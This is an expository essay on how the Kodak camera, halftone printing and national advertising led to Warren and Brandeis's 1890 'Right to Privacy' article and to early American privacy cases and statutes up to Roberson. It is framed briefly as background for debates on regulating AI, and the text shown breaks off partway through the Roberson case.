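# The portable camera, privacy law and legal adaptation to AI

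## The portable camera, the mass press and the law available in 1888

Between the late 1880s and about 1905, it became cheap in the United States to take a photograph, print one in a newspaper or on a poster, and advertise a branded product nationwide. Newspapers could now publish the faces of people who had never agreed to appear in them, and a flour company could put a stranger's picture on its posters. People complained, some sued, and over the next hundred years American judges and legislators developed a body of law in response. Its best-known parts are the right to privacy, a claim to keep one's image and private life from publication without consent, and the right of publicity, which lets people control and usually sell the commercial use of their identity. Legislatures also passed statutes against particular uses of pictures.

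People now cite the same history in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI). American lawmakers mostly left the camera alone and dealt with particular wrongs that people did with it, and some writers expect, or recommend, the same treatment for AI. In 1888 George Eastman, a manufacturer in Rochester, New York, put the first Kodak camera on sale. Judging the comparison with AI requires some knowledge of how photography had changed by then and what an injured person could already do in court.

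### From the studio to the street

Photography was a big business long before handheld cameras. By 1850 Americans were spending between $8 million and $12 million a year on photographic portraits, and portraits made up 95 percent of all photographs, according to *Kodak Camera* (Lake, 2019). Photographers took most of these portraits in studios, with the sitter's knowledge and cooperation, because the equipment was bulky, the chemistry took training, and the sitter had to keep still in good light.

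Photographers of the 1860s and 1870s mostly used wet plates, sheets of glass that they had to coat with chemicals, expose and develop within minutes, before the coating dried. Dry plates, which factories coated in advance, kept for months, and by the 1880s they were sensitive enough to capture a moving subject. According to *The Digitized Kodak Catalog Project*, by the camera dealer Pacific Rim Camera, Eastman received a patent for coating dry plates in 1880 and started a company to make them the next year. Roll film followed, with a light, flexible strip in place of a stack of glass plates.

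The 1888 Kodak held a roll of film inside a small box. The owner pressed a button for each picture and, when the film ran out, mailed the camera to Eastman's factory, where workers developed the film, made the prints and loaded a fresh roll. The camera cost $25, and processing and reloading cost another $10. Pacific Rim Camera puts the $35 total at about $1,194 in 2026 money, so this was at first a hobby for people with money to spare. The one-dollar Brownie camera did not arrive until 1900.

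Smithsonian magazine's *How the Rise of the Camera Launched a Fight* reports that Eastman's company had sold 1.2 million cameras by 1905. It also says the company had persuaded nearly a third of the population to take up photography. These figures are hard to reconcile, because 1.2 million cameras among some 84 million Americans is one for every seventy people. Richards and Solove (2007), in *Privacy's Other Path*, date Eastman's cheap "snap camera" to 1884, but the first Kodak came out in 1888 and a camera that most households could afford came out in 1900.

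### Faces in newspapers and advertisements

Most snapshots stayed in family albums, but newspapers showed people's faces to strangers. According to figures cited by Richards and Solove, the number of newspapers rose from 100 to 900 between 1850 and 1890, and their readership grew from about 800,000 to more than 8 million.

A press could lay down black ink or leave the paper white, but it could not produce grey, so engravers had to redraw a photograph by hand before a newspaper could print it. The halftone process broke the photograph into tiny dots of different sizes, which the eye blends into greys. Publishers adopted it broadly in the 1890s, as Mintie (2021) explains in *'Photography VS the Press'*, so in 1888 the mass printing of photographs was still a few years away. A single mounted photograph of a celebrity could cost five dollars, while a newspaper full of halftones cost pennies.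 Publishers copied many of their portraits from studio photographers without asking. They also bought snapshots, and paid twice the price of a posed studio picture for those that caught famous people unawares.

Advertisers also wanted photographs of people. Manufacturers were by now creating demand for branded goods across the country (Kodak alone spent $750,000 a year on advertising by the end of the century), and around 1900 photographs began to replace older kinds of illustration in their advertisements. Companies particularly wanted pictures of respectable-looking women, but such women did not want to appear in advertisements. There were no commercial models to hire or stock pictures to license, so advertisers bought portraits from studios without the sitters' knowledge. Abigail Roberson, a teenager, sued after finding her face on a flour advertisement and lost in New York in 1902. In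 1904 a widow named Elizabeth Peck had her portrait taken in a small Iowa town, and Smithsonian magazine reports that the photographer sold the negatives to Duffy's Pure Malt Whiskey. Newspapers across the country then printed her face above an endorsement by a nurse who had supposedly taken the whiskey for years and given it to her patients, though Peck was not a nurse and did not drink.

Blaming "the camera" for all of this conflates three acts: taking a picture, circulating it, and using it to sell something. The Kodak made pictures easier to take. Reginald Vanderbilt, who horsewhipped a man for allegedly photographing him without permission, was angry about the taking. Halftone printing made pictures cheap to circulate, and national advertising made it profitable to use them to sell things. Peck did not object to being photographed, since she had gone to the studio of her own accord,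 and Duffy's did not need a portable camera because it could use a studio's old negatives. A rule against one of these acts can leave the other two unregulated, and the law of 1888 had gaps of this kind.

### Common law, equity, tort and statute

Much of the law in England and the United States was common law, which judges make by deciding cases. Each decision guides later ones, so a lawyer with a new problem looks for an old case that resembles it. A statute, which is a law passed by a legislature, can create an entirely new right, but it covers only what its words cover. A tort is a civil wrong, such as battery or trespass, for which the injured person can sue, usually for money.

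The English Court of Chancery developed equity as a separate body of rules for disputes in which the ordinary courts' awards of money did not do justice. Its most useful tool is the injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it, which a judge can enforce with fines or prison. An injunction is more useful than damages to someone whose portrait is about to go on sale, because it stops the sale. But judges did not grant one merely because a defendant had behaved badly. In *Day v Brownrigg*, an English case of 1878, a householder objected that a neighbour had given his own house the same name. Lord Justice James held that an injunction required "an invasion of a legal or equitable right", and the householder lost because he had no such right in a name.

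In 1888, a person with a grievance about a photograph had to bring it under one of four existing rights: contract, confidence, property or reputation.

### The four remedies

A contract is an agreement in which each side gives something in exchange, which lawyers call consideration. The customer pays and the photographer supplies prints. They need not discuss every point, because a judge can imply a term that any ordinary bargain of the kind would include. In *Tuck v. Priester*, decided in 1887, the owners of a picture hired a printer to make a fixed number of copies, but he made extra copies and sold them for himself at a lower price. The owners registered their copyright only afterwards. The appeal judges disagreed about how the copyright acts applied but agreed unanimously that the printer had broken his contract. This remedy is limited because a contract binds only the people who made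 it.

Breach of confidence came from equity and did not depend on a contract. The claimant had to show that someone had received information in trust and then misused it. English judges applied the doctrine in 1820 against an employee who copied his master's veterinary recipes, and in 1825 against a medical journal that printed a surgeon's lectures from a student's notes. It could also reach people outside the original relationship. When a publisher named William Strange obtained copies of private etchings by Queen Victoria and Prince Albert, the Lord Chancellor ruled against him, partly because the copies must have originated in a breach of trust at the royal printer's. American legislatures added to this body of law, and by 1879 two-thirds of the states had statutes that bound telegraph employees to secrecy. Richards and Solove argue that lawyers have badly underrated it. But all these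 duties began with a person who had accepted a trust, so they did not bind a passer-by with a camera.

Property law offered two ways to control publication. The older was an author's right to control an unpublished work. Since 1741 English judges had held that the recipient of a letter might own the paper but could not publish the words. This right was little use to the subject of a photograph, who had not made it. The newer way was statutory copyright. English photographers had no copyright in their work before the *Fine Arts Copyright Act 1862*. Congress extended American copyright to photographs and negatives in 1865, in an act that *The Forgotten Origins of Copyright for Photographs* (Mostly IP History, 2017) calls extremely terse. Who held the copyright depended on who had paid. A customer who hired a photographer was entitled to it rather than the photographer, but a photographer who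 took a picture free and for his own benefit was entitled to it rather than the sitter. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, stated the rule in those terms in *Lumiere v. Pathe Exchange* (1921), citing a case of 1894.

That older case shows how well copyright could work for a photographer. The *New York World* had printed a portrait of the actress Marie Jansen by the New York photographer Benjamin Falk without his permission. The statute set a penalty of one dollar for every infringing copy, and Falk alleged 260,183 copies. The paper settled for $5,000. Publishers then lobbied Congress, which in 1895 capped such penalties at $5,000, as Mintie recounts. Jansen, whose face had helped to sell the paper, was not a party. Monetary remedies mattered because, as *The Scope of Artistic Copyright in Nineteenth-Century England* points out, a newspaper's print run had usually gone out by the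 time an injunction was granted.

The last remedy, libel, is the tort of damaging someone's reputation in writing or print. It could be used against strangers because it required no earlier dealings between the two sides, but the claimant's standing with others had to be harmed. In *The Right to Privacy*, the Boston lawyers Warren and Brandeis (1890) argued for a new right against unwanted publicity and set out the limits of libel. The publication had to expose its subject to hatred, ridicule or contempt, so a flattering portrait was not libellous. Hurt feelings alone were not enough, though they might raise the damages once the claimant had proved some other legal injury. Peck, a teetotaller, could at least complain of a false statement that she drank whiskey, which she would not want her neighbours to believe.

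Lawyers had noticed the problem well before the Kodak. Jameson (1869), in *The Legal Relations of Photographs*, thought that a secretly taken photograph would be a libel if someone published it maliciously to ridicule its subject or expose a physical defect. Jameson also wondered whether selling extra copies of a lawfully taken portrait might violate "a sort of natural copyright" that people have in their own features. The support for this was a newspaper report that a lady at the Austrian court had won a case after an artist sold her likeness as that of a notorious woman in another city, but Jameson could not find out the legal ground for the decision.

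### *Pollard v. Photographic Co.*

A case from Rochester, Kent, tested these remedies on an ordinary portrait. A Mrs Pollard had her photograph taken by Jacques Max, who traded as the Photographic Company. Max later offered copies for sale as a Christmas card, and she asked for an injunction. Neither side gave evidence of what they had said to each other, so Mr Justice North presumed a transaction of the usual kind. According to *A Photographic Case*, published in New Zealand's Temuka Leader in May 1889, he considered whether a photographer employed by a customer may print copies for his own use and sell them without her permission.

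North decided that the photographer could not sell the prints. The bargain included an implied agreement that prints from the negative were for the customer only, so Max had broken his contract. He had also broken a confidence, because Mrs Pollard had let him take the negative for one purpose and he had used it for another. North compared him to a clerk who reveals his master's accounts. Sources differ somewhat on the role of property. According to the Temuka Leader, North held that the copyright belonged to Mrs Pollard, and Warren and Brandeis thought he had felt a need to rest the decision on property as well. Richards and Solove stress his statement that a judge could stop the sale whether or not any property was at stake. Libel law did not help Mrs Pollard, because a pretty Christmas card would not lower her reputation. She won a permanent injunction and her costs.

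American judges quickly adopted this reasoning. In *Moore v. Rugg*, decided by the Supreme Court of Minnesota in July 1890, a photographer had sold a woman portraits of herself and then given another print to a detective, who used it in a way she called highly improper. The court cited *Pollard*, found the same unspoken promise, and allowed her to sue. It said only that she could recover at least nominal damages, a token sum.

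A photographer's promise protected the sitter much less once a print had passed into other hands. In 1894 the family of the inventor George Corliss tried to keep his portrait out of a published biographical sketch. A federal judge in Massachusetts first granted an injunction, believing that the publishers had taken the picture from a photograph that Corliss's widow had lent them on conditions. In *Corliss v. E. W. Walker Co.* he lifted it after learning that they had bought a different print in a Providence shop months before they had any dealings with her. He reasoned that, whatever the photographer had promised Corliss, the publishers "were not a party to it". He also relied on Corliss being a public man, so the case does not settle what a private customer could have done about a print from a shop.

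*Pollard* had already exposed a wider gap in the law, which gave people little protection against photographs taken by strangers. During the argument, North asked Mrs Pollard's counsel whether he disputed that a person who had taken the negative "on the sly" might exhibit copies. Counsel conceded the point, because there would then be "no trust or consideration to support a contract". The studio's barrister went further, arguing that "a person has no property in his own features". On these arguments, the owner of a new Kodak who photographed a woman in the street had broken no promise and betrayed no confidence, and held whatever copyright there was in the snapshot. She could sue only for libel, and only if the picture, or the words printed with it, damaged her name. Even Richards and Solove, who think the law of confidence could have done far more than Warren and Brandeis allowed, accept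 that *Pollard* did not extend to a snapshot by a stranger.

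## The right to privacy as Warren and Brandeis argued for it

On 15 December 1890 the Harvard Law Review published *The Right to Privacy* by Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis. They had been classmates at Harvard Law School and partners in a Boston law firm until 1889, when Warren left to manage his late father's business. Glancy (1979), in *The Invention of the Right to Privacy*, cites the legal scholar Paul Freund for the view that Brandeis, later a United States Supreme Court justice, did most of the writing.

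Warren and Brandeis wanted judges to stop strangers from publishing people's pictures and private affairs, and they claimed that judges could do this without waiting for a statute. They argued that judges had spent centuries extending the common law from injuries to bodies and land to injuries to feelings and to intangible things. Judges who protected unpublished letters and etchings said they were protecting property, but Warren and Brandeis argued that privacy explained those decisions and property did not. The law of contract and confidence had been enough to protect a portrait while the photographer needed the subject to sit for it, but not once a stranger could take the picture unseen. They concluded that judges should recognize a right to privacy that binds everyone, including people who have never dealt with the person they expose.

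### From blows to hurt feelings

According to Warren and Brandeis, the earliest common law gave a remedy only for physical interference with a person or a person's possessions. Judges then let people sue for assault, the fear of a blow, with the first reported award of damages in 1348 or 1349. Householders gained a claim against smoke, smells and noise. By 1356 people could sue for slander, meaning spoken attacks on their reputation, and by 1745 a man could sue someone who had turned his wife's affections away from him. Property also expanded from land and cattle to books, trade secrets and the goodwill of a business. In 1742 an English judge still refused to treat a trademark as property, but the law later recognized it as such. Warren and Brandeis called the whole development inevitable and credited the common law's "beautiful capacity for growth", which had spared people from waiting for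 a legislature.

Warren and Brandeis noted in their footnotes that the law had stopped growing in some places. A person could recover damages for fright caused by an assault, but not for fright caused by another person's carelessness. They conceded that such distinctions were not logical, though they thought them useful in practice. They also conceded that American law did not compensate people for hurt feelings alone.

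Herbert Spencer Hadley pressed that point in the Northwestern Law Review in October 1894. *The Right to Privacy's Place in the Intellectual History of Tort Law* (Leebron, 1991) calls his piece the leading early criticism of Warren and Brandeis's article. Hadley argued that a claim for invasion of privacy was really a claim for mental anguish, which the law did not accept as a reason to sue. Warren and Brandeis had already argued that, since hurt feelings could raise the damages for another wrong, a claimant needed only to show that the publication was itself a wrong. This answers Hadley's point about damages, but neither it nor a list of earlier extensions of the law establishes that publishing private matter was a wrong in 1890.

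Hadley also denied that judges could take the next step on their own authority. He argued that the law grows because new facts fall under old principles, and that if judges made up new principles according to conscience, people would lose the certainty on which their property depended. Warren and Brandeis accepted much the same test. They wrote that applying an existing principle to new facts is not judicial legislation, though they added that judges had in fact legislated constantly, and quoted the English jurist John Austin in praise of the practice. Judge Thomas Cooley, whose treatise on torts gave them the phrase "to be let alone", quoted a similar test from an English case of 1789. The phrase gave them little support because, as Leebron points out, Cooley had used it only about assault and battery. The two sides therefore disagreed mostly about whether judges in the old cases had already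 been protecting privacy under another name. If they had not, the article was proposing a new law rather than describing existing law, and the proposal should have gone to a legislature.

### The diary, the gems and the royal etchings

The usual explanation of the old rule against publishing other people's letters was that the writer owned the words, which makes sense for a manuscript that the author could sell. Warren and Brandeis gave the example of a man whose diary records that he and his wife dined apart one evening. Nobody who got hold of the diary could lawfully publish the entry or the news in it. An author's property lies in the wording, but the rule protected the fact, or as they put it, "not the intellectual product, but the domestic occurrence". Likewise, nobody could publish a list of the letters a man had written, although copyright would not prevent it. Their hardest example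 for the property explanation was a man's private collection of gems, which has no author. They thought hardly anyone would claim the right to publish a catalogue of it, although gems are no more intellectual property than "a collection of stoves or of chairs".

The catalogue comes from *Prince Albert v. Strange*, the High Court of Chancery case over Queen Victoria's etchings, which Lord Chancellor Cottenham decided in February 1849. The Queen and Prince Albert made etchings of their children, friends and dogs for amusement, printed most of them on a private press, and kept the plates locked up. They once sent some plates to a printer in Windsor, and one of his employees apparently made extra prints for himself. Jasper Judge bought these and planned an exhibition with Strange, a publisher. Judge wrote a catalogue describing sixty-three etchings, and Strange printed fifty-one copies. When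 the royal couple objected, Strange gave up the exhibition but insisted that he was free to publish the catalogue. His counsel argued that it copied nothing, because a man who looks at etchings forms ideas about them and may publish those ideas. Counsel also asked whether the owner of a house or tree could stop somebody from publishing a drawing of it on the ground of privacy.

Cottenham kept the ban on the catalogue. He reasoned that a copy and a description have the same effect by different means, since the public learns from either one about work that its maker has the right to keep to himself. Warren and Brandeis quoted his remark that "privacy is the right invaded" as a sign that he saw a principle broader than property.

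The remark is weak support for that claim. Strange had argued that the Prince should first prove his title in an ordinary court, and Cottenham made the remark while explaining why the injunction could not wait. Counsel had said that the injunction must rest on property or breach of trust, and Cottenham answered that both existed in the case. The gem collection example is even weaker authority. Knight Bruce, the judge who first granted the injunction, had only claimed "leave to doubt" that a stranger could lawfully describe another person's private possessions. He also observed that such catalogues could sell for good prices, so publishing one might cause the collector an ordinary financial loss.

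Warren and Brandeis had a stronger argument about the effect of the order. Ordinary ownership of a thing does not include a right to forbid everyone else to describe it, but Cottenham's order forbade such descriptions. The summary at the head of another report of the litigation, *Attorney General v Strange and Others*, mentions a legal right to preserve "the privacy of his unpublished works", apart from any breach of trust.

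But that right protected works, and Warren and Brandeis needed it to protect faces too. Judges protected a casual letter as fully as a fine poem, so the reason could not be the author's labour, the quality of the result or any plan to publish. The only reason left, they thought, was respect for the author's personality, which a person expresses in conversation, conduct and "facial expression" as much as in writing. A critic could answer that a letter-writer chose to set something down, while a woman's features are not a message to anyone. Warren and Brandeis considered a version of this objection and replied that living a noble life takes more effort than writing about one. Their reply rules out labour as the test, but it does not show that a court which protects a letter must also protect a face.

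Hadley mainly argued that the precedents did not support a right to privacy, but he also objected to the remedy. Injunctions came from equity, which he wrote acted on principles "connected with the ownership and enjoyment of property". Lord Eldon, an earlier Lord Chancellor, had supported this view in an 1818 case about private letters, saying that he could act only to protect "civil property". But Hadley's rule was too narrow. In the 1825 case of the surgeon's lectures, Eldon himself doubted whether there was any property in words not written down, and relied on the breach of confidence. In 1849 Cottenham spoke of equity's "original and independent jurisdiction" to prevent what it regarded as wrongs, including breaches of trust. Equity therefore did protect people who had no property at stake, although in these cases somebody had betrayed a trust. Hadley's objection also did not apply to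 claims for money, which did not need equity.

Warren and Brandeis could have used better American precedents than the ones they chose. In 1881 the Supreme Court of Michigan upheld a judgment for a woman whose doctor had brought a friend with him while she was giving birth. The judges wrote that she had "a legal right to the privacy of her apartment at such a time". In 1887 a federal court in Wisconsin heard a dispute over the sale of 60,000 letters that customers had written to a seller of medical appliances. The buyer wanted the names and addresses for his own advertising, and the court protected the letter-writers' interests although none of them was a party to the case. Leebron describes both cases and notes that the article cites neither. But they involved a private room and private letters, not what a stranger could see from the pavement.

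### When nobody has to sit

The *Pollard* judge had protected a studio customer by finding an unspoken promise in her contract with the photographer. Warren and Brandeis argued that a judge who reads into a contract a term the parties never discussed is really declaring that public morality requires the rule, so the rule should hold even where there is no contract. Contract and trust might have been enough for "the prudent man" while photographers could seldom take a picture unless the subject consciously sat for it. Once they could take pictures secretly, the remedy had to come from tort, which lets a person sue someone with whom he has no agreement.

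Warren and Brandeis found the same gap in older cases that did not involve cameras. A man who opens an unsolicited letter has made no contract and accepted no trust, yet he may not publish it. Someone who learns a trade secret by eavesdropping has accepted no trust either, and they doubted any court would let him use it.

An obvious objection is that a gap in the law is a reason to pass a statute, not proof that judges already have the power to fill it. A letter in The Nation earlier in 1890, headed "The Photograph Nuisance", had proposed such a statute, which would have made it a crime to sell a photograph without the sitter's consent or to publish one in an advertisement. The best reply on Warren and Brandeis's behalf is that they inferred the right from the cases on letters and etchings, not from the gap, and used the new cameras to explain why judges could no longer rely on narrower grounds.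 Their argument about photography therefore depends on their reading of *Prince Albert v. Strange*, and anyone who rejects that reading is left with only a good case for legislation.

Extending the law of confidence would not have closed the gap either, because a person photographed on the street has confided in no one. Strange lost even though he denied knowing that anyone had obtained the etchings improperly, but in his case someone had still betrayed a trust.

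Warren and Brandeis concluded that privacy rights were "rights as against the world", which everyone had to respect, like the right not to be punched. They based privacy on "inviolate personality" and extended it to a person's appearance, sayings, acts and relationships. Leebron contrasts their focus on the injured person's right with the approach of Oliver Wendell Holmes, whose *The Common Law* (1881) had organized torts around the defendant's conduct. For Holmes the main issue was whether the defendant had behaved badly enough to be liable. Leebron thinks some early critics rejected the new tort because they did not see tort law in terms of rights.

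### Six limits, two remedies and a draft crime

The article sets out six rules for the scope of the right, borrowed mostly from libel and literary property:

1. Anyone may publish matter of public or general interest. A newspaper should not tell the world that a retiring private citizen stammers or cannot spell, but it may say so of a man running for Congress.
2. Anyone may disclose private matter in circumstances where libel law would excuse a defamatory statement, such as a court hearing or a legislative debate.
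3. Gossip by word of mouth gives no claim unless it causes some specific loss.
4. People lose the right when they publish the facts themselves or consent to publication. Showing something to a few people for a limited purpose does not count as publishing it.
5. A publisher cannot escape by proving that the matter is true.
6. A publisher cannot escape by proving that he bore no ill will.

Warren and Brandeis's right to privacy is wider than libel because neither truth nor good intentions is a defence. They compared their rule on truth with French practice. A law of May 1868 imposed a fine of 500 francs for publishing a fact of private life in a periodical, if the person concerned complained. A ministerial circular the next month ruled out arguing in court over whether the fact was true, on the ground that airing it would be worse than the original offence.

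Hadley thought the limits left only a "shadow" of a right, too thin to interest an ordinary person, and that free speech and the law of defamation would not allow narrower limits. He was partly right. The exception for public interest is so elastic that Warren and Brandeis admitted they could not define it exactly, and they expected courts to reach only the more flagrant breaches. But a claim over the use of a private person's face on a flour poster would easily survive all six limits, as would claims over much of the society gossip that angered them.

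Warren and Brandeis proposed damages in every case, with substantial compensation for hurt feelings even where the victim had lost no money, and an injunction "in perhaps a very limited class of cases". Their preference for damages is odd, because the English decisions they relied on most had ended in injunctions, and money cannot make a secret private again. The Nation doubted that the remedies would do much good, because people who valued their privacy were unlikely to file a complaint that brought them more publicity.

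Warren and Brandeis also wanted criminal penalties, which they accepted only a legislature could create. A Boston lawyer, William Dunbar, drafted a bill that they printed in a footnote. It applied to anyone who published a statement about another person's private life in a periodical after that person had asked them in writing not to. The maximum penalty was five years in prison. Dunbar exempted statements about public office, business and professional life, and "any act done by any person in a public place". The bill mentions statements but not photographs.

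### One street photograph under four rules

Suppose that in 1891 an amateur with a Kodak photographs a woman walking down a Boston street without her noticing. He sells the print to a newspaper, which publishes the flattering, accurate picture with her name underneath.

| Ground of claim | What it protects | Her claim | What would change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defamation | Her standing with other people | Fails, because the picture does her no discredit | A caption that exposed her to ridicule |
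| Copyright | Control over copies of the picture | Fails, because the amateur took it for himself and any copyright is his | Hiring and paying him to take it |
| Confidence | Trust between people who have dealings | Fails, because she had none with him | Sitting for him in a studio |
| Privacy, as proposed in 1890 | Her say over whether the public sees her | Probably succeeds, since truth and good motives are no defence | Running for office, or publishing the picture herself |

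A woman photographed in the street has a claim only because the newspaper printed the picture. The remedies in "The Right to Privacy" are for publication, so an amateur who keeps the print in an album owes her nothing, and Reginald Vanderbilt would still have had no claim over the mere taking of a snapshot. A harder problem is that she was in plain view. Unlike the eavesdropper or the dishonest printer's employee, the photographer got past nobody's precautions. Warren and Brandeis could reply that being seen by fifty passers-by differs from being seen by fifty thousand readers, much as showing a letter to a friend differs from printing it. But she did not choose the passers-by as a letter-writer chooses a friend. The article calls a private individual's right to prevent "public portraiture" the simplest case for extending the law, but does not discuss where the picture was taken. Dunbar's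 exemption for acts in a public place suggests that at least one of their circle would not have protected people photographed in the street.

### Whether the camera caused the article

The law professor Amy Gajda begins her book excerpt in Marketplace's *How a pair of tights contributed to legal protections for privacy* (2022) by remarking that tights and a snap camera seem to have started it all. In June 1890, a photographer in a box at the Broadway Theatre in New York took a flashlight picture of the actress Marion Manola performing in tights. She won a temporary injunction, and no one appeared in court to oppose making it permanent. Warren and Brandeis cited her case as a sign that American courts would soon have to decide about a right to privacy. But the case is a poor example of how people used handheld cameras. According to Leebron, the photographer was acting for the manager of Manola's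 own company, who wanted a picture to advertise the show.

Newspaper coverage of the wedding of Warren's daughter could not have provoked the 1890 article, although this was the usual explanation for decades. William Prosser, a law school dean, gave that account in 1960. But Warren had married only in 1883, and *About Ned*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review's online forum, gives his daughter's age in 1890 as six. Glancy attributes the story to Prosser's imagination.

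In April 1905 Brandeis reminded Warren that "The Right to Privacy" had come from Warren's suggestion and his "deep-seated abhorrence of the invasions of social privacy". Warren agreed two days later. They were recalling events from fifteen years earlier, but neither had an evident reason to invent them. The quoted lines do not mention cameras. Glancy adds some humbler motives. The article advertised their law firm and gave material to the young Harvard Law Review, which Brandeis had helped to found and for which he served as treasurer.

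In *What if Samuel D. Warren Hadn't Married a Senator's Daughter?*, Gajda (2007) looked for press invasions of the Warren family's privacy in about 60 newspaper stories from Boston, New York and Washington, most of which no scholar had analysed before. Some of them reported family tragedies in intrusive detail. Warren's wife was the daughter of Senator Thomas Bayard, and Gajda concludes that the article would not exist without that marriage. The stories show that Warren had much to resent, but not that he would have kept quiet without the marriage. *About Ned* also fairly objects that the Bayards were public people, whom the article's exception for matters of public interest left partly exposed. This objection is weaker than it might seem, because Warren and Brandeis also held that everyone, public or not, could keep some things from popular curiosity, and a family's grief is plausibly one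 of them.

*About Ned* suggests another motive, that Warren wrote to protect his younger brother Edward, known as Ned, who was gay. In April 1890 Ned leased a large house in Sussex, where he lived with a circle of like-minded men. Newspapers had just been full of a London scandal over wealthy men who paid telegraph boys for sex. The dates fit, and Warren and Brandeis's article does complain that newspapers print "the details of sexual relations". *The Roots of Sexual Privacy* likewise places sexual privacy at the article's origin. But *About Ned* infers the motive from what Warren would have known and feared, and cites no letter in which he connects the article with Ned, so the theory remains a conjecture.

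E. L. Godkin, a newspaperman, published an essay on reputation and privacy in Scribner's Magazine in July 1890. He called privacy "one of the luxuries of civilization" and claimed that everyone has a natural right to decide how much the public should know about them. He saw no effective remedy except social disgrace for the newspapers responsible, and he thought even that was imperfect. Warren and Brandeis cited the essay and later denied that it had prompted them, but Glancy finds its influence in their sweeping history of human sensitivity and in some of their rhetoric about the press. Godkin had been making the case for a decade. In an 1880 essay, eight years before the first Kodak went on sale, he used the words "right of privacy" and recommended French law as a model.

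His target in both essays was the press, which was also Warren and Brandeis's main target. They named "instantaneous photographs" alongside "newspaper enterprise" as the invaders of private life, but the long denunciation that follows is all about gossip columns. They considered protection from having one's private affairs discussed in print "more important and far-reaching" than protection from portraits. They would very likely have written a similar article even if George Eastman had never sold a camera. Photography gave them an easier case to argue, because a judge who had just protected a studio customer would find it awkward to explain why a woman photographed without her knowledge deserved less protection.

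## Court or legislature: New York and Georgia, 1890 to 1911

Warren and Brandeis held that judges could protect privacy without a statute, and Hadley denied it. They disagreed about institutional choice, or who should change the law when a new practice exposes a gap in it. That choice also affects what the law says. A judge has to justify a decision by a principle that later judges must apply to similar disputes, while legislators can ban one practice without explaining why they left similar ones alone. A judge's ruling also applies to the dispute that prompted it, whereas a statute usually covers only what people do after it takes effect.

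In both New York and Georgia, an advertiser used a person's portrait without permission, and the victim's case reached the state's highest court. New York's court refused to recognize a right to privacy in 1902, and the legislature passed a narrow statute the next year. Georgia's court recognized the right in 1905.

### Portrait bills before 1903

In March 1888, Republican congressman John Robert Thomas introduced "A Bill to Protect Ladies" in the House of Representatives. Advertisers were using pictures of Frances Cleveland, the president's wife, to sell products from cosmetics to ashtrays. According to History News Network's *Privacy Was Doomed by Imagining it as Property*, the bill would have protected only women, and only those married or related to American citizens, from the "vulgar and unauthorized use" of their likenesses in advertising. It covered the wrong that Abigail Roberson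 later suffered. The bill did not pass. History News Network gives no reason, but Congress was an awkward place to seek such a law because the states ordinarily dealt with wrongs between private people.

In February 1897, State Senator Timothy Ellsworth introduced the *Anti-Cartoon Bill* in the New York State Senate. It would have made it a crime to print "any portrait or alleged portrait" of a New York resident without written consent, punishable by a fine of at least $1,000 and at least a year in prison. The bill made no exception for politicians, criminals or news, so an editor who ran a drawing of the governor without his consent would have faced prison. But it listed only newspapers, magazines, pamphlets and books, not posters, labels or packages, so a flour company could have argued that it was still free to print people's portraits on its posters. The bill never became law, most likely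 because it was so broad that every newspaper in the state had reason to fight it.

In 1899, four years before New York acted, California banned the publication of a resident's portrait without written consent. The ban had an exception for public officials, and the legislature later repealed it. *A Teen Girl's Stolen Photo Sparked America's First Battle Over Image Rights* (Gandhi, 2026) reports that New York's 1903 statute is reputed to be the first state privacy law, but this is true only if California's ban does not count as one.

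Pennsylvania's experience suggests how such bans fared. Frederick Pusey, a state representative, wanted to stop cartoonists from drawing politicians in any non-human form. His bill failed, but Governor Samuel Pennypacker signed a similar one in May 1903. Cartoonists across the country attacked it, and according to the Historical Society of Pennsylvania's *Effect of the Penna. Anti-Cartoon Law* (1903), the state never enforced it and repealed it in 1907. Legislators could therefore write broader rules than Warren and Brandeis had asked of judges, but these laws targeted the press, which could attack them in print every day.

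### An actress, a doctor and a statue

New York judges had been hearing privacy claims since 1890, before Roberson's case, which History News Network treats as the first court fight over privacy. In *Pavesich v. New England Life Insurance Co* (1905), the earliest American case the Supreme Court of Georgia could find was Marion Manola's suit over the flashlight picture of her in tights. *Privacy and the Other Miss M* (Glancy, 1989) describes an earlier quarrel between Manola and the theatre manager Benjamin Stevens, who became the main defendant in that suit. In 1889 she refused to perform until a fellow actor apologized for pushing her on stage, and Stevens told reporters that he could only ignore her until she returned to her duty. Nobody opposed her suit the following year, so no judge had to decide whether a right to privacy existed, and her victory had almost no value as a precedent.

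Other New York trial judges soon granted injunctions after hearing both sides. In 1891 a physician stopped a mineral springs company from publishing a recommendation of its product that it had falsely attributed to him. In *Marks v. Jaffa* (1893), a newspaper had printed a man's picture beside another person's and invited readers to vote on which was more popular. Judge McAdam ruled that no newspaper could use a person's name or picture "for such a purpose without his consent". Both rulings protected people's control over their names and faces, although the judge in the first case relied on the damage to the physician's professional reputation.

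The Court of Appeals, New York's highest court, first considered the matter in a case about a statue. Mary Hamilton Schuyler, a charitable woman from a prominent family, had died in 1877. A women's association planned to exhibit a statue of her as "the typical Philanthropist" at the Chicago exposition of 1893, in the same room as one of the suffragist Susan B. Anthony. Her nephew and stepson Philip Schuyler objected that nobody had asked the family, that his aunt had hated publicity and that she had not shared Anthony's opinions about women. He testified that he was suing mainly to establish the principle of privacy. The lower courts blocked the statue.

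The New York Court of Appeals reversed the lower courts in *Schuyler v. Curtis* (1895), with only Judge John Clinton Gray dissenting. Judge Peckham's majority opinion did not decide whether a right to privacy existed. He held that "Whatever right of privacy Mrs. Schuyler had died with her", so her relatives could complain only of injury to their own feelings. The injury also had to be one that a reasonable person would feel, and he thought a dignified statue in honour of a good woman could not cause it. Peckham added that making the statue during her lifetime might have violated her right, which left room for a claim by a living person with stronger grounds for distress. Gray answered that the trial judge had found the family's distress to be real, and that a person's name and memory deserved as much protection as Prince Albert's etchings.

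### *Roberson v. Rochester Folding Box Co.*

Roberson was a teenage orphan in Rochester, the home of Eastman's factory, but her case did not involve a portable camera. Daniel Kornstein, a New York lawyer, recounts in *The Roberson Privacy Controversy* (2006) that she had sat for photographs at a studio, and that her boyfriend told her a friend of his would make a portrait from them. In 1967 she said that she had not imagined what would become of it. Gandhi reports that she discovered the portrait on a bag of flour at a neighbour's house.

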